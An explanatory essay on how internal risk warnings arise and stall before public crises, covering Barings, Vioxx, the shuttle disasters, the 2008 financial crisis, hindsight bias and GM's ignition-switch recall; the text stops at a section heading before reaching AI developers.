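# Internal Risk Warnings Before Public Crises, from the 2008 Financial Crisis to AI Developers

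## What an internal warning is and how it travels

An internal warning is a statement by someone who works in or for an organization, made to someone else there, that a named practice, product or exposure could cause serious harm or loss. Inquiries into banks, carmakers, a nuclear operator, an aircraft maker and AI developers have all found such statements. Outsiders usually read them only after the harm, mostly for mundane reasons. The warning goes to a colleague or manager, who seldom has any duty to publish it. If it reaches a regulator, the regulator often keeps it confidential. Courts, legislatures and commissions of inquiry can demand a company's e-mails, but rarely do so until something has gone wrong. As a result, the public almost never reads equally alarmed warnings from organizations where nothing went wrong.

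Barings, one of England's oldest merchant banks, is a clear example. In mid-1994, its internal auditors objected that Nick Leeson, who traded futures for the bank in Singapore, also ran the back office there, which recorded and settled trades, and they recommended separating the two jobs. Four senior executives, including the investment bank's chief executive, saw the report. By February 1995, Leeson still held both jobs, and about $1 billion in losses from unauthorized trading had bankrupted Barings. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) draws on the Bank of England's report after the collapse, which described the missed warning signs.

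The financial crisis of 2008 did the same kind of damage on a far larger scale. In the years before it, American lenders made home loans to many people who could keep up the payments only if house prices kept rising. Banks bought the loans, pooled thousands of them, and sold investors securities that passed on the borrowers' monthly payments. They then pooled pieces of those securities into new ones called collateralized debt obligations. House prices fell from 2006 on, borrowers stopped paying, and the securities lost value, including those held by Citigroup and other large banks. Many of these firms had bought their holdings largely with borrowed money. A bank that has 30 dollars of assets for every dollar of its own money loses that dollar if the assets fall by about 3.3 percent. Lenders could not tell which banks were close to that point, so they cut their lending to nearly all of them,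 and the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The people who checked the original loan files could see the trouble early, but several sales separated them from the firms that would bear the loss.

### The terms

Suppose a cheese factory swabs its floor drains every week for listeria, a bacterium that can kill people with weak immune systems. A positive swab is a signal, meaning an observation, test result or alert that could support a warning but that nobody has yet presented as one. The laboratory technician gives a warning by writing to the plant manager that the same strain keeps returning and could get into the cheese.

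The manager is the recipient, meaning the person or body the technician addresses the warning to, whether or not they have the power to act on it. The response is the manager's decision to act, study the matter further, accept the risk, reject the warning, or leave it unanswered. Leaving it unanswered counts as a response because, like a rejection, it leaves the drains as they were. The technician escalates the warning if she takes it to the head of food safety at headquarters because the manager cannot or does not settle the matter. The warning surfaces when it becomes known outside the company and its confidential overseers, for example through a newspaper or a court file.

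The weekly table of swab results is a routine risk report, because the laboratory sends it to headquarters on schedule whatever the results are and doesn't ask anyone for a decision. A remark that the night shift is short of staff is a complaint, but it becomes a warning if the person adds that nobody now cleans the drains and that a customer could die as a result. A university microbiologist's article predicting outbreaks in factories with old floors is a forecast. It may well be right, but she wrote it without seeing this factory's swabs.

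In the case of the painkiller Vioxx, an internal e-mail provided something outside critics could not, the judgment of a senior person who knew the product from the inside. In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial by the drug's maker, Merck, in which patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on naproxen, a competing drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic urged caution in print the following year. While this debate took place in the journals, Merck's chief scientist, Edward Scolnick, had e-mailed colleagues that the cardiovascular risks "are clearly there," as Choo recounts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after more than 80 million patients had taken it.

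### Five steps, and a stop at each

A complete warning has five steps: someone recognizes the danger and tells somebody; the recipient answers; the organization acts; someone tells an outside overseer, such as an auditor or a regulator; and the public learns of it. Real warnings skip steps and return to earlier ones. The warning in the cheese factory could stop at any step.

A failure to recognize a risk is easy to miss. Each time a swab from a drain comes back positive, a cleaner scrubs the drain, and the technician swabs it again, gets a negative and closes the entry. Over two years she closes eleven entries without ever comparing them. A later investigator will find eleven signals but no warning, because nobody recognized the pattern.

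Suppose she does lay them side by side and writes to the manager. The manager treats the message as information and forwards it to the quality department, whose head assumes that the manager is dealing with it. She gets no answer, though nobody has refused her anything. The wording and routing of a warning matter a good deal. After a piece of foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during its launch in 2003, NASA staff and contractors asked three times for pictures of the damage in orbit, once in person, once by telephone and once by e-mail. According to Choo, the mission's managers cancelled all three requests because they had not come through the proper channels, the managers did not believe that foam could seriously threaten the shuttle, and taking pictures would delay the schedule. He describes these as requests for information, made to learn how bad the damage was. Such a request puts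 less pressure on a busy manager than a statement that the crew could die.

A manager can also agree with a warning and still not act on it. Tearing up the factory floor would close the line for two weeks, so the manager books the work for January, after the holiday orders. The Barings audit recommendation also stalled at this stage. Four senior managers had received it, but one man still held both jobs.

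In November a government inspector visits. He asks for the tests on finished cheese, which are all clean. The drain results are in a different file and no one mentions them, so the warning doesn't reach him even though no one has lied.

Or he may find the drain file and order repairs in a letter that his agency treats as confidential. Shoppers won't know about it in December. The technician's e-mail will stay in her mailbox unless people fall ill in February, in which case investigators will find it and the evening news will report it.

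That second ending is presumably common, and it means a stop is not always a mistake. The strain might never have left the drain, and a manager who closes the line at every alarm cannot keep producing cheese. People who start from the illness and work backward can miss this because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it.

Choo sorts the failures in his cases into three types. In an "epistemic blind spot", people miss the warning because it does not fit what they believe. In "risk denial", they notice the warning, which often comes in a formal letter or report, but discount it. In a "structural impediment", they understand its significance, but rules and divided roles keep them from responding effectively. All three occur inside the organization, so they do not explain why a warning never reaches regulators or the public.

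### Turner: the danger that nobody put together

The sociologist Barry Turner analyzed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years, and in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he divided a disaster into stages. At first, people hold accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions based on them. During the incubation period that follows, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. A precipitating event exposes them, the disaster strikes, rescuers improvise, and afterward people revise their beliefs.

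*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, sets out the four groups of reasons he gave in the book for why the events go unnoticed. First, people hold rigid assumptions, fix on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Second, they cannot handle the amount of information or the noise in it. Third, they let breaches of the rules pass because the rules are unknown or out of date. Fourth, they are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down the danger. Turner also observed that powerful groups get to specify which hazards they recognize, and may clash with people who see the situation differently. He wrote that organizations achieve a minimum of coordination by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same kinds of consideration.

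Later writers often use "incubation" for years of ignored warnings. James Reason, another well-known accident theorist, summarized the idea as warning signs that people ignore, misunderstand or come to accept as normal. Turner's own definition was narrower. In a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, he limited the incubation network to events that people fail to perceive or misperceive. He added that an incident caused only by a bad response to a recognized warning is more likely to be an accident than a disaster. Under his definition, unlike the broader one, most warnings fail because people don't recognize them, so an inquiry should find scattered pieces of information in many people's files, hardly any of which anyone had raised as a danger. Only his point about fearing the worst concerns how people respond to warnings, since it covers those who see things going wrong and do nothing.

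Charles Perrow, the American sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), raised a problem with this kind of evidence. He called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine systems that failed and leave out systems with the same characteristics that did not. Turner's 84 reports therefore cannot show how many incubation periods ended without a disaster. Perrow's own theory also implies that warnings cannot prevent every accident. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can step in, small faults may combine in a way that no one could have foreseen or warned about. But he later judged that only a few disasters are of this kind, and attributed the vast majority to organizational and cultural causes.

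### Vaughan: the danger that everyone had signed off

The space shuttle *Challenger* disintegrated 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hours earlier, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold could affect the O-rings, the rubber seals between the booster segments, and advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

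The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the Challenger case because it looked like misconduct by managers who knew the risk and gambled. In the National Archives she found instead that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a shuttle had returned. They would find damage, work out a cause, apply a fix and fly again. Because the shuttle kept returning, the engineers and their managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat departures from their own norms as normal. She paired it with "structural secrecy," which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains as a lack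 of communication within the layers of NASA's administration.

In Vaughan's account, the engineers looked at the damage, discussed it and accepted it through the proper channels. Summaries tend to make this sound more like bad faith than it was. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a notice of Vaughan's book on a US government site about patient safety, describes a culture in which people minimized, explained away or dismissed unwelcome test results. An inquiry into such a case should find plenty of documents, many of them signed. The warning stops when somebody finally says that this time is different and the recipient asks for proof. Thiokol's engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and each earlier decision to fly had made it harder to argue against flying.

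The loss of *Columbia* seventeen years later is a weaker second confirmation than it seems, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the accident report that compares the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes. That chapter, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), reported that foam may have come off on every mission, and the heading of its comparison used both Turner's phrase "failures of foresight" and "normalization of deviance." Elsewhere in the report, the Board described an organization that tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification while its safety staff stayed silent. The agreement shows that Vaughan's idea fits a second case when she applies it herself.

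### Hirschman: the person who has to decide

Turner and Vaughan explain what groups come to see. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes the choice facing someone who has already seen that things are going wrong. A customer or member of a declining organization can leave ("exit") or speak up in the hope of changing it ("voice"). Loyalty discourages people from leaving, which gives voice more time.

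Exit and voice affect each other. Voice carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses those who would have complained the loudest. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. He argued that the customers most likely to complain had already switched.

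For warnings, this suggests that a poor answer may not lead to the escalation that should follow it. The technician whose manager never replied takes a job at another dairy instead of escalating. Her successor starts with no history of the problem beyond eleven closed entries. On the simplest reading of Hirschman, a technician with no other dairy within fifty miles should speak up more, because she cannot leave. That holds only if speaking up is safe. If she could lose her job for it, she may well stay and keep quiet, and the warning never reaches a recipient.

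Hirschman also described a subtler failure, involving American officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War. Their colleagues gave them the role of resident dissenter, listened politely, and discounted their objections in advance. People in that role get a response to every warning, but their warnings don't change anything. By the same logic, those who take a warning outside the organization will mostly be people who have already left, or who have stayed but given up on being heard.

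## Establishing what an organization knew before a crisis

Suppose people do fall ill from the factory's cheese in February, and an investigator finds the technician's e-mail. Newspapers will say the factory knew. That could mean the manager read a clear warning in October and ignored it, or that a vague note sat unopened in the mailbox of someone on leave. To find out which, the investigator has to reconstruct the warning from the file.

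### Reconstructing a single warning

A researcher trying to establish what an organization knew starts by finding the original warning, because people who retell a warning tend to leave out its hedges. If the warning was an e-mail, the researcher needs the whole thread and any attachments, since a summary in a lawsuit may include only one sentence of it.

Then he dates each document. An e-mail records when it was sent, but somebody may have added the date on a memo later, and a draft may never have left its author's computer. He also works out the last day on which the recipient could have prevented the harm. If the contaminated cheese left the factory on January 20, an e-mail of February 3 could have led to a recall but could not have kept the cheese out of the shops.

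An investigator quotes internal messages in their original wording. Someone who wrote "We might want to look at drain 4 again" reported a possible problem but didn't warn that a customer could die. After an outbreak, colleagues may sincerely remember the message as such a warning. Likewise, NASA staff asked for pictures of *Columbia*, but it would be wrong to say they predicted its loss.

"The company knew" has to mean that particular people in the company knew. The investigator lists everyone who received a warning, then looks for signs that they opened it, forwarded it or mentioned it in a meeting. A striking document can easily be mistaken for evidence of what other people knew. On June 13, 2008, three months before Lehman Brothers failed, the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, wrote in an e-mail to its chairman that the question was when and how Lehman would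 go out of business, "not whether". *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) quotes the e-mail in testimony that followed an inquiry with more than 250 interviews and some 35 million pages of documents. The e-mail is good evidence of what the two central bankers thought, but on its own it proves nothing about what Lehman's executives thought.

The reply to a warning is usually the hardest part to find. The manager may have answered by telephone or in person at the laboratory. Before recording "no reply," the investigator checks the manager's sent mail, the minutes of the next few meetings and the maintenance budget, and asks both the manager and the person who sent the warning. A plumber's invoice from November would show that someone took action, even if nobody wrote back.

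Last, he compares the harm in the warning with the harm that occurred. Suppose the patients turn out to have salmonella from a batch of raw milk. The technician was right to worry about the drains, and the factory was wrong to leave them, but she did not predict this outbreak. If the patients do have listeria, he can check whether it is the strain she named. He should also read her other warnings. If she had predicted an outbreak every month for three years, the fact that one prediction came true would be weak evidence of what the manager should have believed that month.

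### Which sources to trust first

Sources on what someone knew on a given day rank roughly from strongest to weakest: documents from the time, sworn testimony, inquiry findings, settlements, press accounts based on unnamed staff, and memoirs.

Documents from the time carry the most weight because the people who wrote them did not know the outcome. They can still mislead, because some people write memos mainly to protect themselves, and a lawyer choosing from a large number of e-mails will quote the most damaging ones.

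Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and in a trial the other side can question them. But they speak after the event, often with a reputation to defend. Valukas gives an example of a shifting account, though from an interview rather than a trial. In February 2008, Christopher Cox, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, told a Senate committee that the agency could act quickly if it saw weakness in the parent companies it supervised. In January 2010, he told Valukas's team that the agency's legal authority reached only the Lehman subsidiary that dealt in securities, not Lehman itself. The earlier statement is better evidence of what Cox believed in 2008, because he made it before he had Lehman's bankruptcy to explain.

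An inquiry's report interprets documents and testimony, so an original document, such as an e-mail, is a better source when readers can get it. Often they cannot, and much of what outsiders know about the Barings audit comes from the Bank of England's report. An inquiry with the power to demand files can also find evidence that nobody would have volunteered. Its findings are weakest when it infers from a document what the recipient "must have" understood.

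A settlement alone does not show what a company knew, because the company may have paid either because it did what the plaintiffs allege or because a trial would have cost more. The two sides negotiate any statement of facts included in the settlement, and in many cases the company admits nothing. When a company does admit a particular fact, that admission deserves more trust than the rest of the text.

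When a newspaper quotes unnamed staff, readers cannot judge how close the speakers were to the events or whether they hold a grudge. Two such sources may also have heard the story from the same third person. Still, these accounts often appear first, and investigators can use them to decide which documents to request. If no court or commission has examined a company, such accounts may be nearly the only evidence of what it knew.

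Memoirs rank last as evidence of what an organization knew before a crisis, because a memoirist writes years later, chooses the episodes, and usually looks fairly good in them. But if a memoir reprints a dated letter, the letter can count as a document from the time.

### Fischhoff: reading the file when you know the ending

Even when an organization's records are complete, people who read them after a crisis already know what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his work on this problem. She examined how people blamed the Navy's commander for missing signals buried in noise before the attack, and wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Fischhoff quotes her in his 1975 paper on three experiments, which a medical journal later reprinted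 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first experiment, Fischhoff had students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of a real but obscure event. The events were the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each had four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the description. The other four also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of them read a false ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the description and rated how relevant each fact in it was.

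Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, compared with 57.2 percent among those who had read that the British won. A Gurkha victory did not happen, but students who had read that it did gave it 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times and made 24 such comparisons. The probability rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told that an outcome had happened multiplied its odds more when it had seemed less likely beforehand. This is a problem for people who study disasters, because most disasters seemed unlikely before they happened.

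The outcome students believed also affected how relevant they found the evidence. One sentence in the Gurkha text said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Knowing the outcome can have the same effect on an investigator reading the cheese factory's files. After a listeria outbreak, the e-mail about the drains looks like the most important message of the autumn, but if a freezer had exploded instead, he might hardly notice it.

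An outbreak is evidence that the drains were dangerous, so it is reasonable to raise the estimate of danger after learning of one. Fischhoff accepts that people can learn from an outcome in this way, but his other two experiments tested whether they can set the knowledge aside. In one, he gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were 9.2 points above those of students who had never seen an ending. In the other, he asked 94 students to guess what other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. The gap between those who had an ending and those who did not was 8.7 points. Neither effect was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. The members of an inquiry attempt much the same task when they judge what a reasonable manager would have concluded in October.

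The size of the hindsight effect is unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. When they pooled all their comparisons, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Hindsight therefore can't be assumed to explain every warning that looks clear today. Ten points is also far too little to make a vague remark about a drain look like a clear warning.

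Hindsight also affects what people remember of their own views, which is one reason memoirs rank so low. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An executive who writes in 2015 that he had grave doubts in 2006 may be misremembering in good faith.

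A partial remedy is to use a reviewer who does not know the outcome, like the group in Fischhoff's experiment that was never told the ending. The investigator can give the factory's autumn files to a food scientist who has not heard of the outbreak and ask her to rank the dangers she sees. If she puts the drains first, the manager has less of an excuse. This hardly works for Lehman Brothers, because it would be difficult to find a qualified banker who does not know that the firm failed.

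### Warnings from firms where nothing happened

Even if an investigator corrects for hindsight when reading a file, the way files become public can bias the evidence. Much of the evidence about the mortgage business consists of e-mails in which staff dismissed the securities as garbage. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) notes that civil lawsuits unearthed these e-mails. Investors sue when they lose money, so nobody sued over the e-mails at firms whose securities paid out in full, and nobody knows whether staff there were as dismissive.

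Studying only cases that ended in crisis is selection on the outcome, which Perrow objected to in accident reports. It also leaves researchers unable to tell what share of internal warnings becomes public. They could count the public warnings, but not all the warnings that staff have ever given, because most of those sit in private mailboxes. Nor can they estimate the total from the public ones, because a warning is much more likely to become public if a disaster followed. To measure the share, a researcher would need to choose organizations at random, read all their files whether or not they had a crisis, and apply a strict rule for telling a warning from a complaint.

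An invented example shows how much the missing files matter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 firms have a crisis, so the base rate, or the share of all firms that have one, is 2 percent. Suppose also that 18 of those 20 firms, or 90 percent, have a recorded warning. An inquiry into the 20 crises will make a damning-sounding finding that staff had warned of 18 of them.

Now suppose that 30 percent of the other 980 firms have a similar warning on file. That makes 294 firms, so 312 firms have a warning altogether, and 18 of the 312 have a crisis, or 5.8 percent. A warning nearly triples the risk, yet about 94 percent of the warned firms come through without a crisis. Changing the 30 percent, and nothing else, gives these results:

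| Firms without a crisis that have a warning | Number of such firms | All firms with a warning | Share of warned firms that have a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 67 | 26.9% |
| 10% | 98 | 116 | 15.5% |
| 30% | 294 | 312 | 5.8% |
| 60% | 588 | 606 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 882 | 900 | 2.0% |

In every row, the inquiry finds warnings in 18 of the 20 crises. Its evidence is the same whether a warning indicates a greater than one-in-four chance of crisis or, as in the bottom row, has no predictive value. The inquiry could determine which row is correct only by checking the files of the healthy firms.

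The example may understate how often the warnings were right, because it doesn't distinguish false alarms from warnings that prevented a crisis. Some of the 294 firms that had no crisis may have avoided one because a manager listened. If 30 of them did, then 48 of the 312 warned firms, or 15.4 percent, would have had a crisis if managers had ignored the warnings.

Warnings can still be worth checking at 5.8 percent. If a proper check always prevented the crisis, checking all 312 would be worthwhile if a crisis cost more than about 17 times as much as a check. People who triage incoming warnings can also improve on these odds by considering the content of each one, which the example leaves out.

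### Did the mortgage insiders know?

The official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". Many people concluded that Wall Street knew a housing crash was coming and sold mortgage securities anyway. Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking at what people in the mortgage business did with their own houses, which didn't require access to anybody's e-mail.

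"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used the registration list for the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, to sample 400 people who worked on mortgage securities. Most were vice presidents and managing directors who priced and traded the securities. The study deliberately included more people from firms that later became notorious, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. Public property records showed which homes each person had bought and sold. A home is a large part of most people's wealth, and nobody's job requires them to buy a second one, so the purchases should reflect what the managers really expected.

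Managers who knew the crash was coming should have sold homes beforehand, or at least not bought more. But bonuses were also high in those years, and bonuses help people buy houses. The study therefore compared the managers with two other groups of 400 people each. The first was analysts who followed the shares of large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms and also earned more in the boom, but had no special insight into mortgages. The second was lawyers outside real estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

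In 2005, the managers sold about 2 homes without replacing them for every 100 owners, compared with 4 for the analysts and 6 for the lawyers. They also bought more, at about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 owners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts was statistically significant after adjustment for age and for already having several homes, but the gap with the lawyers was not. Relative to the analysts, the managers bought especially heavily in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York, although that comparison rests on few people.

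"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" also compares each person's home trades from 2000 to 2010 with simply keeping the homes they owned at the start. All three groups would have done better by keeping their original homes, and by this measure the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers who sold the securities, who would be the most likely to know what was in them, did 6 points worse than those who bought them for investors. The managers' home purchases during the boom were also no more modest relative to their incomes, though the income figures, which come from mortgage applications, are rough. The managers did sell somewhat more homes in 2007 and 2008, but this seems to come largely from people who had lost their jobs.

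This is strong evidence that mid-level managers in the business did not generally expect a national crash. It is much weaker evidence about what they knew of the mortgages themselves. The managers were not subprime borrowers, meaning people with poor credit records, and someone could know that the loans in a pool were bad while expecting house prices in Los Angeles to keep rising. The paper acknowledges this, and also that its data did not cover the rest of the managers' finances. A manager could in principle have bet against housing through shares, although that was difficult and costly at the time. The averages would also look almost the same if ten of the 400 managers had seen the crash coming and written to their bosses. The paper also did not set out to sample the people who checked the original loan files.

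Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020), in *Anticipating the financial crisis*, looked at bank executives who sold shares in their own banks before house prices peaked in mid-2006. The more the top five executives sold, the worse the bank's shares did in the crisis, and the link was stronger at banks with more exposure to real estate. At those banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in these sales went with a further drop of about 13 percentage points in the share price. Sales by independent directors did not significantly predict share performance. Akin and colleagues conclude that insiders knew their banks were taking excessive risks, and note that these executives did not change their banks' policies.

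The two results can both be true, because they concern different people and different beliefs. A chief executive could think that his bank had borrowed too much without expecting house prices to fall across the country, while a trader at the same bank could be confident enough in house prices to buy a beach house. Share sales are also ambiguous evidence, because an executive with most of his wealth in one bank has good reason to sell some of his shares, and more reason if the bank is risky, whether or not he foresees a crisis. An investigator still needs the dated message and the reply to show that a particular executive knew of a particular danger.

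## Recognizing a fault as a danger: General Motors' ignition switch

For more than a decade, people at General Motors (GM) wrote to one another about an ignition switch that turned too easily, and most of them treated it as a nuisance. After GM recalled the cars in 2014, its board hired Anton Valukas, who had led the Lehman inquiry, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents. They found many warning signs, but until about 2009 the staff who saw them thought the switch was only an inconvenience.

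In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models, a small spring-loaded plunger, called a detent, held the ignition key in the "run" position. The detent was too weak, so a heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could turn the key back to "accessory," the setting that powers the radio with the engine off. If this happened while the car was moving, the engine, power steering and power brakes cut out, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

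The stall and the crash could easily be part of the same accident. A GM recall document published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) describes cars that ran off the road or hit something small shortly before a bigger impact. The first jolt could turn the key, leaving the driver without an airbag in the bigger impact.

### How a stall became an inconvenience

GM's specification called for a torque, or turning force, of 20 newton-centimeters, give or take 5, so no switch should have turned at less than 15. In February 2002, an engineer at Delphi, which made the switch, reported a figure as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. A 100-gram weight at the end of a ten-centimeter lever would be enough to turn a switch that loose. The engineer added that a fix could crack parts, wear out the detent and impair the electrical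 functions. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the part, replied that if more torque would destroy the switch, Delphi should do nothing. He called the part "the switch from hell" and let it go into production.

GM learned of the problem before either car went on sale. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), which analyzes 619 pages of engineering documents, traces it to pre-production versions of the Ion, in 2001, and the Cobalt. In 2005, a GM engineer test-driving a Cobalt hit the key with his knee and the engine shut off. GM categorized the problem he reported as an annoyance rather than a safety issue, as its chief executive, Mary Barra, confirmed at a June 2014 hearing (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

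The engineers chose the label because they believed that a driver whose engine had stopped could still steer to the side of the road, even without power steering, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). That is often true on a quiet road, though much less so in heavy traffic. But the engineers were considering only the steering. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), his statement to a Senate subcommittee, Valukas said that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to accessory disabled the airbags. Unlike the shuttle engineers in Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance, who knew what a failed O-ring could do, the Cobalt engineers accepted a risk without knowing what it was.

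Whether GM labeled the fault a safety defect or an inconvenience determined whom it had to tell. Under American law, a carmaker that decides a defect is related to safety has five working days to notify the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and must also notify owners. An inconvenience carries no such deadline, and engineers can weigh the price of a repair against the number of complaints.

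One GM employee did recognize the danger of this kind of stall. In October 2005, she was driving a Chevrolet Impala home at 45 miles per hour when she hit a pothole, the ignition slipped out of "run" and the car shut off. The driver behind had to swerve around her. "I think this is a serious safety problem," she wrote in an e-mail after taking the car for repair, adding that she was "thinking big recall." She imagined a customer with children in the back seat on a busy highway, and suggested a switch with a stronger detent. Her e-mail was a clear internal warning, although it concerned a different model from the Cobalt. GM announced the Impala recall in June 2014.

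### Many committees and one part number

GM had committees to consider changes to cars already in production. One of them, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, included engineers from different vehicle systems who were supposed to notice when a fault in one part affected another. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), GM sent dealers a notice on February 28, 2005, explaining that drivers could accidentally turn off the ignition because of the switch's low torque, and that the car might stall. GM told dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains, but did not send the notice to customers. The report also describes a presentation the committee received on March 1, which offered two "Best Solutions," neither of which improved the switch.

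The engineers then debated in committees whether any possible fix was worth the money. Valukas attributes this focus on cost to their failure to recognize a safety defect. Barra said the report had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. Both statements can be true, since the engineers thought they were trading money against convenience. When GM recalled the Ion and related models, it estimated the cost of the switches at $34.3 million for 840,153 cars, or about $41 a car.

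NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes the Valukas report's finding that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees." Valukas could not establish who had made the decisions. Barra told him about the "GM nod," in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute," in which people cross their arms and point their fingers at others. The nod is particularly bad for a warning, because the person who raised it leaves thinking that someone is dealing with it.

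In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a change that made the switch harder to turn, but he kept the old part number. GM's investigators later noticed that the Cobalt's accident data differed markedly before and after the 2008 model year. To explain the difference, they looked for parts that had changed. Because the switch had kept its part number, they assumed it was the same and overlooked it as the cause.

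A column in the trade magazine Auto Service World defends keeping the same part number. It argues that carmakers commonly track small changes by the drawing's revision number, and that a slightly stronger spring would not justify a new part number when the problem was only one of convenience. If so, misclassifying the stalling as a matter of convenience helped keep the number unchanged. But DeGiorgio also told GM's safety engineers years later that he had never changed the switch, which the numbering custom doesn't explain. Fortune (2014) called his alleged deception perhaps the most important reason for the delay. It may well be the main reason investigators were confused after 2006, but it can't explain why the committees left a known stalling problem in place in 2005.

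### Who held which piece

By 2007, GM staff had noticed that airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalt crashes. They treated the failures as a new problem, although others in the company had known for years that the ignition key slipped. The engineers who had studied the stalls didn't know about the airbag failures, and the investigators who studied the airbag failures didn't connect them with the stalls, even though GM's databases held information about both. Some of the testing was also fairly gentle, with the safety team driving around a company parking lot to try to reproduce drivers' complaints (Insurance Journal, 2014).

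GM's lawyers treated the crashes as legal claims. By 2011, outside lawyers had warned the company's legal staff that GM might have to pay punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem for so many years, but the legal staff were not the ones examining the switch. In its lessons from the case, the Association of Corporate Counsel notes that in-house lawyers do not review all the documents in every claim, and that junior ones tend to stick to the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain there is a problem. At GM, nobody could be that certain without information from another department.

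NHTSA also had some of the evidence. It reviewed data on the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010, and both times decided that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Yet people outside GM had linked the airbags to the switch as early as 2007, and investigators working for NHTSA on a fatal 2006 crash in Wisconsin had noted that the switch moved.

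Part of the trouble was that the form carmakers use to report deaths and injuries had no code for the ignition switch, so an analyst could not simply search for deaths involving it. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) gives two examples. In 2004, rising water swept a woman and her four-year-old daughter off the road after their Saturn Ion stalled, and GM filed the case under "Engine and Engine Cooling." It filed the Wisconsin crash under "Unknown."

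Up to about 2009, the case fits Turner's narrow definition of incubation, in which people fail to perceive the danger or misperceive it. The later years fit much less well. By 2009, GM had worked out that the airbags depended on the position of the key, according to Tim Murphy, the congressman who chaired the 2014 hearing. Valukas found that by 2011 staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be to blame, but still showed no urgency. From then on, GM's problem was increasingly how it responded to the danger rather than whether it perceived it. Barra, who had run product development since 2011, testified that she first heard of the switch problem on January 31, 2014.

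### Words that staff should not write

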